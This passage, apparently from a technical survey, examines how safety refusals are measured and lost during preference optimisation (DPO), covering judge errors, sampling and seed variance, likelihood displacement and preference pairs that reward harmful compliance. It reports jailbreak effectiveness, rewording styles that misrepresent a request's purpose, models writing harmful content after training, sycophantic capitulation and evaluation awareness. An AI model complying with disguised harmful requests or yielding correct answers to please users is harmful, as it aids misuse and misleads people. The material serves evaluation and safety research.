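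This instability matters most when listing the prompts on which a model stopped refusing, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall refusal rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the result from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen recommends one response per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Stability also varied by subject. For the same model, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. HarmBench includes copyright requests, so its score may vary more than expected for a benchmark of its size.

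Latif and colleagues saw a comparison reverse when they repeated a test. They tested several versions of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, twice on the same 200 prompts with greedy decoding. One retrained version's rate of unsafe responses was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original's in the first test and 5.5 points lower in the second. They also had the judge label the second set of responses five times, and all five labels agreed in 98.7% of cases, so the reversal came mainly from differences in the responses. For their main test, they generated eight responses per prompt.

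More responses help only up to a point. If $p_i$ is the probability of an unsafe response to prompt $i$, and $\bar h_i$ is the share of unsafe responses among $K$ samples, the variance across prompts is

$$
\operatorname{Var}(\bar h_i) = \operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr]
$$

Increasing $K$, the number of responses per prompt, shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from differences between prompts. Once each prompt has a few responses, adding prompts is a better use of the same computing time.

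### Hold the measurement fixed

A large, statistically significant difference can still come from the measurement rather than the model. Scores from different checkpoints are comparable only if evaluators use the same prompts, judge and generation settings. Even then, the judge may make different mistakes on different checkpoints.

#### The judge

Chang and colleagues checked WildGuard, the judge for all six Olmo 3 development benchmarks, against human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 400 responses to jailbreak prompts from 150 small models without seeing WildGuard's labels. They estimated that about 30% of responses were not refusals, compared with 55% according to WildGuard's labels. WildGuard identified nearly all the responses they considered compliant, but about half of those it labelled as compliant were refusals or, in some cases, incoherent text.

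This could make the fall on WildJailbreak look larger than it was. In the audit, people confirmed 55% of WildGuard's non-refusal labels on that benchmark. If the same rate applied to Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct both after SFT and after DPO, the real fall in refusals would be about 18 points instead of 32. If DPO also led the model to refuse in a style that WildGuard detects less often, the real fall would be smaller still. The audit covered only models with one billion weights, so its error rates may not apply to a 32B model.

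A correction for a judge's errors on one checkpoint may not suit another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges on responses to jailbreaks and found that their accuracy depended strongly on which model had written the responses. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges did little better than guessing. The safest check is for people to label a sample of responses from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

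Using several judges can also reveal that a change in score depends on the judge. Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku, Claude Opus and a GPT model label the same responses, and the judges marked about 23%, 11% and 16% as unsafe, respectively. Each judge was highly consistent with itself. Their rankings of checkpoints mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but there were exceptions. Haiku rated the Olmo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning on general chat as much less safe than the base model, with unsafe rates of 67% for the chat model and 50% for the base model. The GPT model found almost no difference (31% and 33%), and Opus rated the chat model as safer (21% and 28%).

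Some evaluators search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" instead of using a classifier. This takes little compute and always gives the same label to the same text. But it counts a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, and it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. Preference training often changes style, so the refusal rate measured this way can change even when the model helps with the same requests as before. Latif and colleagues told their judge to ignore tone, so that a cheerful refusal counted as safe and actual instructions given reluctantly counted as unsafe.

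Answer length can also affect the score. Their code gave the judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any text longer than 6,000, so if a later checkpoint writes longer answers, the judge may miss more of the harmful content.

#### Temperature and system prompt

Moderate changes in temperature had little effect on the unsafe rates of the Olmo 3 7B Instruct SFT checkpoint, but higher temperatures changed them substantially. At a temperature of 1.3, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 8.3% on SORRY-Bench and 14.1% on AILuminate, more than twice the rates at 1.0. At 1.6, SORRY-Bench's own judge classified no response as fulfilling a harmful request, because the text had become incoherent. A very low unsafe rate can therefore result from incoherent output rather than safer behaviour.

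Ettinger and colleagues found that their Think reasoning models' text quickly broke down at the low temperatures they had used for OLMo 2. Comparing an old score from greedy decoding with a new one from sampling could show a change that training did not cause.

A system prompt, the instruction a developer places before the conversation, can also change how often a model refuses. Latif and colleagues trained versions of VibeThinker-3B with a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, then tested them without it. The version with the highest average training reward gave unsafe responses 15.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the original model. The test also used new prompts and different sampling settings, so the missing system prompt may not be the only reason the unsafe response rate barely changed despite the high training reward.

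#### Missing answers and visible reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes run out of tokens before they reach an answer. In the greedy audit, VibeThinker-3B answered only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate requests, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. The unsafe rate is 18.3% of the answers, or 11.7% of all requests if every missing answer is counted as safe. Most of the unfinished responses repeated the same text over and over. With sampling at a temperature of 0.6, the model answered 97% of the prompts in a separate test. Evaluators should therefore report the share of prompts answered alongside the unsafe rate.

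Another choice is whether to judge the reasoning. A model may work out harmful instructions in its visible reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. Anyone who runs an open model can read both. Latif and colleagues define three measures:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{Ans}} &= h(x, y^{\text{ans}}) \\
h_{\text{Any}} &= \max\bigl\{h(x, y^{\text{tr}}),\; a\,h(x, y^{\text{ans}})\bigr\} \\
h_{\text{Full}} &= h(x, y)
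\end{aligned}
$$

The judge's decision $h$ is 1 if a piece of text gives real help with the harmful request $x$, and 0 otherwise. The model's output $y$ consists of the reasoning $y^{\text{tr}}$ and the final answer $y^{\text{ans}}$, and $a$ is 1 if there is an answer and 0 if there is not. The first measure applies the judge only to the answer and excludes prompts that got no answer. The second applies the judge to the reasoning and the answer separately, and counts the response as unsafe if $h$ is 1 for either. The third applies the judge to the whole output at once.

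The choice of which parts of a response to judge can change the size of an effect. When Latif and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3 8B, unsafe answers rose by 1.7 points, which could have been chance. Responses in which either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe rose by 5.2 points, which was clearly significant. Judging the whole output can also give a different result from judging its parts. For the original VibeThinker-3B, the judge marked 41 of 1,600 responses as safe overall after marking their final answers as unsafe.

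The Olmo 3 safety scores cover only the final answer, so they could not show a change in the reasoning itself.

### Repeat the training with another seed

Training is also partly random. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Two DPO runs with the same data and starting checkpoint but different seeds can therefore end with different refusal rates, and testing only one of them more thoroughly will not show this difference.

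Chang and colleagues ran DPO on OLMo 2 1B three times from the same SFT checkpoint, changing only the DPO seed. The three models refused 52.9%, 46.6% and 48.1% of WildJailbreak prompts, counting harmful and harmless ones together. Refusal rates varied by 7.6 points on a set of prompts that test over-refusal and by 2.8 points on StrongReject. When they repeated all of post-training with the same seeds, refusal rates changed by at most 1.6 points on any benchmark, so most of the variation came from the seed.

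The 32-point fall in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is about five times the range for WildJailbreak, while the 9-point recovery is much closer to that range. Even if the released model clearly refuses more of these prompts than its DPO checkpoint, another reinforcement learning run might recover less, or nothing. A larger model may also vary by a different amount, and the only direct way to measure that is to repeat the stage.

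#### Does another model fail on the same jailbreaks?

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues studied which prompts a model fails on. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, they used three base models with one billion weights that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every base model the same SFT and DPO, based on the Tülu 3 recipe, with two post-training seeds each, which produced 150 models. Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 harmful jailbreak prompts at temperature 1.0.

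For each prompt, the study calculated the share of responses that were not refusals. It then measured the correlation between these shares for pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models had the same pattern of refusing some prompts more often than others.

| What the two models share | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
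| The same base model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the base model nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

Two models from the same base failed on almost the same prompts. A new pretraining run on the same data considerably changed which prompts the models failed on, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Reusing the pretraining seed did not make the failures match again. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, models from the repeated and original runs correlated at only 0.844 on average, because tiny differences in how processors do the calculations build up during training.

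WildGuard's errors could have inflated the similarity between models with the same base, since such models often write nearly identical responses. To check this, two of the authors labelled 1,200 responses from four of the models. With their labels, the correlation was still 0.16 higher for pairs with the same base than for other pairs, compared with 0.20 higher with WildGuard's labels. The interval for the human result was wide, from 0.04 to 0.29.

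The prompts that a model starts to fail after one DPO run are a reasonable guide to what another run from the same base model would lose, but a poorer guide after new pretraining. The most effective of the 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of model pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. A team that retrains its base model should therefore search for jailbreaks again instead of only retesting the old ones.

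For overall failure rates, by contrast, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Comparing one model from each of two data collections ranked the collections in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each. Claims about a training recipe therefore need several runs, even when each model's score is precise.

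### Use benchmarks that played no part in development

Developers choose data, settings and checkpoints partly by benchmark scores, so a model can improve more on those benchmarks than elsewhere. Ettinger and colleagues kept four safety evaluations out of this process. The table gives the results for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, where higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
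| StrongReject | 95.5 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| ToxiGen | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WMDP | 39.4 | 34.7 | 33.5 |
| BBQ, accuracy | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.7 |

StrongReject is the most useful of these for checking refusals. Its 2,294 prompts use 37 jailbreak techniques, and a classifier other than WildGuard scores how much harmful help each response gives. The score fell by 6.2 points during DPO and regained 2.4 during reinforcement learning. These changes are about 8 and 2.8 standard errors by the simple formula, but the true uncertainty is larger because the prompts share techniques. This supports the view that DPO weakened resistance to jailbreaks and made some responses more harmful. It also makes it less likely that the fall on WildJailbreak came only from how WildGuard labels responses or from replies that neither refused nor helped.

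The other three benchmarks add little. ToxiGen, which gives the model a list of toxic sentences and asks for more like them, was already at its maximum score after SFT. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could be relevant to weapons. Its score is the share the model gets wrong, so it can fall because the model knows more or answers in the right format more often. BBQ tests for social bias. An average over all four could therefore rise or fall without any change in refusals.

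New benchmarks are also useful because test prompts can resemble the training data. Tülu 3's safety data include jailbreaks that people used on real chatbots, and some of these also appear in public benchmarks. Chang and colleagues compared their roughly 6,500 test prompts with the post-training data and removed 240 for overlap, including every prompt based on 18 of the 114 HarmBench jailbreak templates. If a checkpoint still refuses familiar prompts but no longer refuses new ones, an evaluation that doesn't remove overlapping prompts could miss the regression. Even with unfamiliar prompts, a model may still recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

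Rewording the same requests shows whether refusals depend on particular phrasing. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including slang, appeals to authority, translations and ciphers. Qwen2.5 1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests but 91.5% of those rewritten in the most effective style, which misrepresented the purpose of the request. A low fulfilment rate on ciphers may mean that the model could not decode the requests rather than that it refused them.

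## How preference optimisation can make refusals less likely

DPO can make a model refuse less often even when every preference label is correct. Training can reduce the DPO loss while making both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely. The probability shifts to other answers, some of which may be harmful. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it can undo a model's safety training.

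### Both answers can lose probability

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that DPO lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 12. The loss on the pair is then

$$
\ell = -\log \sigma\bigl(0.1 \times (-2) - 0.1 \times (-12)\bigr) = -\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.313
$$

The chosen answer is now only about a seventh as likely as before, and the rejected answer is about 160,000 times less likely. The loss has still fallen from 0.693, so training seems to be going well. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 5 and the rejected answer's had fallen by 5.

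The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers must have become more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one, such as a refusal in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as harmful instructions. The loss depends only on the two answers in the pair, so it isn't affected by which other answers became more likely.

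The reference model does not prevent this. DPO comes from an objective that penalises moving away from the reference model, but Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to answers in the dataset. The best solution to this narrower objective gives every answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, at most 37% ($1/e$) of its reference probability, provided some answer outside the dataset would get at least as much reward. That is likely when the dataset has only two answers per prompt. The proof is about the ideal solution, which a short training run may never get close to.

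### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether it could happen in a much simpler setting. They used prompts that give a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with one-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens.

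| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
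| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, so gains for them are harmless. When the chosen and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, all the notable gains were of this kind. When they had similar meanings, some probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT, so SFT can't be its only cause.

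The rise of "Yes" in OLMo 1B was large but temporary. It had gained an average of 0.40 after five training steps, across the eight runs in which the loss fell steadily. By step 25, lower-case "no" had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens with the largest gains in any run. The effect was less regular in the other models. With Llama 3 8B, for example, "No" was among the three tokens with the largest gains at step five in only one of five runs.

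#### Why "Yes" can gain

To choose the next token, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden representation. Each token in the vocabulary also has a list of numbers, called its token vector. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a score for that token, then converts the scores for all tokens into probabilities.

When the answers are single tokens, DPO pushes the hidden representation in the direction $W_c - W_r$, where $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. This changes the score of any token $z$ in proportion to

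$$
W_z \cdot (W_c - W_r)
$$

In a made-up example, each token has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how ordinary it is. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1), because the two words are equally negative. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes in this direction, which leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the model already gave "Yes" more probability than "Never", "No" becomes less likely.

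Training also changes the token vectors, which favours the chosen token, so displacement happens only when the other effects are stronger. In the real models, much of the difference between the two tokens' vectors was at right angles to the chosen token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma 2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it.

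### A score for harmful pairs

For longer answers, displacement also depends on how similar the hidden representations of the two answers are. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$
\text{CHES}(y_c, y_r) = H_c \cdot H_r - \lVert H_c \rVert^2
$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the answers are more similar and the chosen one is more likely to lose probability. A second version uses averages instead of sums, so that answer length matters less. If the average for the chosen answer is (2, 0), a rejected answer with the same average gives a score of 0, and one with an average of (0, 2) gives −4.

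The score comes from a formula for how the chosen answer's probability changes at one instant of training. To derive it, Razin and colleagues assumed that training could adjust the hidden representations freely, although in a real model they all depend on shared weights. They also set a group of coefficients to 1. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models they examined.

They then tested the score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two general preference datasets. They ranked the pairs by CHES score, took five subsets of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers in all three models lost more probability when the subset had higher scores. In the subsets with the lowest scores, the chosen answers became more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer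 into the other and the similarity of their final hidden representations, did not predict displacement.

Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden representations in these models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. The version of the score that uses averages is therefore better for choosing training data.

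Other researchers treat similar pairs as a problem too. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a safety method that discards pairs whose two answers differ little in safety, because they give a weak or misleading training signal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using similar pairs only as comparisons, without applying the DPO loss to them directly.

### Training a model to refuse

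Razin and colleagues next used DPO to try to make two assistants, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, refuse more harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one. Both models already refused most harmful requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals.

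| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Refusal erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | 25.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | 41.0 points |

These rates are for the training prompts, but rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For example, Llama gave two nearly identical refusals when asked to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but wrote the email after DPO. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the drop in refusals.

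Some pairs contained two answers that were not refusals, so their chosen answers could have taught the model to comply. To check this, Razin and colleagues trained on each type of pair separately. Refusal rates fell just as they had on the full dataset, even when every pair contained two refusals. This is the clearest evidence that DPO can weaken refusal even when none of the chosen answers comply.

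#### What filtering achieved

Pairs in which both answers were refusals, or neither was, tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one refusal. Razin and colleagues trained again on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. They also tried adding to the loss an SFT term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer, and using SORRY-Bench's own answers, which came from many models and had human labels.

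The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the chosen answers in each run, along with what happened to the refusal rate.

| Training | Gemma 2B IT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

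Filtering raised the refusal rate even though the chosen answers still lost much of their probability. This is probably because the remaining pairs mostly contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, so the probability moved to other refusals. The filtered run improved refusal more than the run with the SFT term, but would have ranked well below it if judged only by the probability of the chosen answers.

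The filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Razin and colleagues did not test whether the filter also helps in general instruction-following, where discarding so many pairs could hurt performance.

### Why rejected answers come to dominate

The chosen answer often gains probability early in DPO and loses it later. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, explain this by comparing how sensitive the loss is to the probabilities of the two answers, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

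$$
\frac{\partial \ell / \partial \pi_r}{\partial \ell / \partial \pi_c} = -\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}
$$

If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the loss is 100 times more sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability than to an equal change in the chosen answer's. This ratio grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely, so training increasingly suppresses rejected answers rather than promoting chosen ones. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, the chosen answers first gained probability and then lost it, while answers outside the pairs gained.

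This ratio overstates the imbalance, because training does not adjust the probabilities of whole answers directly. The loss pushes the log-probabilities of the two answers in opposite directions with equal force. Yan and colleagues also show that the gradients for individual tokens are similar in size for both answers.

A formula from Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, makes the cause clearer. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which changing the weights would raise each one fastest. After one small training step on a pair, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by approximately

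$$
\eta\,\beta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u)\bigr)\,\bigl(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\bigr)
$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $u$ is the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. The first term in the last bracket is the effect of pushing the chosen answer up. The second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, which also lowers the chosen answer if the two gradients point in similar directions. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the chosen answer loses probability once the rejected answer's gradient is more than twice as long as its own.

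That becomes more likely as training goes on. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so it is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.999 at a probability of 0.001. Rejected answers therefore tend to have larger gradients as they become less likely. When Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model, the bracket started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen answer's probability rose and then fell. Each pair also has less effect as its gap widens, because $1-\sigma(u)$ falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 when $u$ is 1 and below 0.01 when $u$ is 5.

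#### Pairs that the model wrote itself

On-policy pairs consist of answers written by the model being trained, while off-policy pairs use answers from other sources. On-policy rejected answers start out more likely than off-policy ones, so they take longer to reach the very low probabilities at which Yan and colleagues expect problems.

They tested this on mathematics problems with two Baichuan 2 models. Before DPO, GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of the 13B model's solutions. That share rose to 37.1% with on-policy pairs and fell to 26.8% with off-policy pairs, in which both answers came from other sources. The difference was much smaller for the 33B model, whose share rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with on-policy pairs and to 46.6% with off-policy pairs. The 33B model also wrote the "on-policy" answers for the 13B model, on the assumption that the two give similar answers.

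The pairs in the refusal experiment were also on-policy, yet they caused severe losses. The difference may be in how the researchers selected the pairs. Yan and colleagues left out problems for which the model's answers were all good or all bad, so every pair contrasted a good answer with a bad one. A model that already refuses most harmful requests will usually write two refusals, so on-policy sampling without such a filter produces the kind of pair that Razin and colleagues found harmful.

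### Disputes over the explanation

Some researchers regard a fall in the chosen answer's probability as a normal result of DPO. *MaPPO* (2025) attributes this view to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO. If the chosen answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average change in log-probability is minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model. KL divergence is never negative, so any change to the model makes these answers less likely on average. On this view, the fall alone is not a sign of damage. The filtered run is consistent with this, since refusals rose there despite the fall.

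Researchers also disagree about which answers become more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer mainly raises that of the model's most likely answer. In its experiments, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO reduced the effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) likewise reports that the harm occurs when rejected answers are already very unlikely, and *SPS* (2026) finds the same squeezing effect in reinforcement learning with GRPO.

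Jian and colleagues used DPO to train a small Qwen model on the question "11 × 12 = ?", with five correct answers preferred over five incorrect ones. They left out the incorrect answer that the model had originally given the highest probability. Training made the correct answers more likely, but it also raised the probability of that incorrect answer.

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing cannot fully explain displacement. They prove that the chosen answer never loses probability in the simplified model used to derive squeezing, where the hidden representation stays fixed. Their paper, *Unintentional Unalignment*, also includes a theorem for answers longer than one token, from which the CHES score comes, although Jian and colleagues object that its theory covers only one-token answers.

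Squeezing, in which probability moves mainly to the most likely answers, also seems a poor explanation for the lost refusals. Gemma and Llama refused about three-quarters or more of the requests before DPO, so their most likely answer was usually a refusal, and squeezing should have made refusals more common. The hidden-representation theory allows probability to move to harmful answers, but it can't predict in general which answers will become more likely.

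Later experiments have reproduced displacement. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs, or passes through the data, on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later epoch. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Displacement was therefore already present after the first epoch, before summary quality fell. The experiment did not measure refusals.

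### How much this explains in production

The refusal experiment used different data from a normal DPO stage. All its prompts were harmful requests, and most pairs consisted of two refusals written by the model itself. In Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage, only about a tenth of the prompts came from safety datasets, and other models wrote the answers.

Displacement could still occur there, because the large and small Qwen3 models that wrote many of the pairs may both refuse the same harmful request. The two refusals would be similar in meaning, though the difference in quality might make their hidden representations less alike. The rejected answers may also be unlikely from the start, because a different model wrote them. Safety scores alone can't confirm any of this, so a developer would also need to know how many pairs contain two refusals and how the probabilities of the chosen answers changed.

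The observed losses don't closely match the experiment either. In the independent audit, DPO raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by only about 2 points, whereas in the experiment, Gemma's and Llama's refusal rates fell by 26 and 41 points on requests from the same benchmark. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct became less safe on jailbreaks rather than plain harmful requests, and it also answered more harmless prompts. A general shift towards answering prompts that look like jailbreaks fits this pattern at least as well as displacement from pairs of refusals. The losses could also come from pairs whose labels favour harmful compliance.

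#### Pairs that have nothing to do with safety

The other nine-tenths of the data could also affect refusals, because all pairs change the same weights. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that adding pairs can lower the probability of a chosen answer to another prompt, even when the preferences do not conflict. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which training on one pair changed the probabilities of related answers in other pairs.

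Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the effect of preference optimisation on tasks outside the preference data. Yuan trained a 4B Qwen model on questions about company filings, with eight random seeds. The preference pairs rewarded detailed written answers and correct tool calls. The loss was length-normalised, as in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but had an added SFT term. The table gives the average change in accuracy on three tasks.

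| Task | In the preference data? | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a tool call | Yes | −3.5 points |
| Extracting three details from a filing | No | −0.6 points |
| Sorting a question into one of five categories | No | −30 points |

The SFT term seems to have kept the chosen answers at about their original probability, and at least 96% of the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from making the rejected ones less likely. Accuracy on the sorting task still collapsed, so stable chosen answers don't show that other behaviour is intact. The sorting task requires only a label, which is very different from the long answers that training rewarded, and short refusals differ from those answers in a similar way. This is only a reason to suspect that general preference data could weaken refusals, because Yuan did not test them and the extraction task, which was also absent from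 the preference pairs, barely changed.

#### When DPO increases refusals

DPO can also make refusals more common. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares how 26 models answer questions about different cultures. It found that OLMo 32B declined more of the sensitive questions as post-training went on, with the refusal rate reaching 18.6% after DPO. These questions are not necessarily harmful, so some of the increase may be over-refusal.

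*MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 preference pairs to teach models to refuse harmless-looking attacks that misuse their access to software tools. Before DPO, no model refused more than 25% of the attacks by the paper's strict measure. DPO raised refusal rates, but the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, still failed to refuse about two-thirds of the attacks. Razin and colleagues do not claim that DPO always weakens refusal, and in their experiments it did not when the two responses in each pair were sufficiently distinct.

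## How to find the preference data behind a regression

Displacement can weaken refusal even when every preference label is correct. Preference pairs can also weaken it more directly when the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses, because DPO then trains the model to comply. Researchers have found such pairs in the preference data for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. If developers can identify these pairs, they can remove them, swap their labels or reduce their influence on training.

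### How these pairs get into the data

Preference pairs can reward compliance when the larger model's answer is always preferred, whether or not it refuses. Ettinger and colleagues built all the Olmo 3 Think pairs this way, again with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and took most of the prompts from the Instruct SFT collection, which includes safety prompts. Pairs that reward compliance could explain why the 7B Think model gave more unsafe answers on AILuminate after DPO, but nobody has tested this by changing the pairs.

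The size of the problem depends on how often each model refuses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for datasets in which one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones. Someone who sees only that feature, and tosses a coin when both answers have it or neither does, can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

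$$
\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert
$$

Curci and colleagues were considering features such as formatting, but the formula also works for refusals. If the larger model refuses 60% of harmful requests and the smaller one 90%, the rule "prefer the answer that complies" is right 65% of the time on those requests. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change this, but using more models can, because the model that refuses less often will not always supply the chosen answer. Refusals may be rare in the dataset as a whole, so a developer should measure the gap on harmful prompts alone.

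#### Safety results for delta learning

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed using model size in place of a judge. They hypothesised that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it could write a better answer than either. They started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint and kept the Tülu 3 preference prompts, but had small models write new answers.

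An appendix gives safety scores for the resulting models. In the table, "refusal" is the average of XSTest, HarmBench and WildGuardTest, and "jailbreak" is the average of the other three Tülu 3 safety benchmarks. The last column is the jailbreak average of the model that wrote the chosen answers minus that of the model that wrote the rejected ones.

| Preference data | Refusal | Jailbreak | All six | Gap between generators |
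|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 | +6.1 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 | −13.5 |

Every dataset lowered the overall average, almost entirely because scores on the jailbreak benchmarks fell. Geng and colleagues suspect the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, but the prompts can't be the whole explanation because the jailbreak average fell by only 0.9 points with one pair of generators and by 15.4 with another.

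Geng and colleagues suggest that the largest drop came from the choice of generators. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so training a model to prefer its answers could make that model less safe. But Llama 3.2 3B is harder to jailbreak than the 1B model, and the model trained to prefer its answers still lost 8.1 points. Taking the chosen answers from a safer model was therefore not enough to preserve refusals. The table has only one model for each dataset, so the training seed may account for some of the differences.

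#### Habits that no single pair shows

A generator can also pass on a behaviour through preference pairs that look harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

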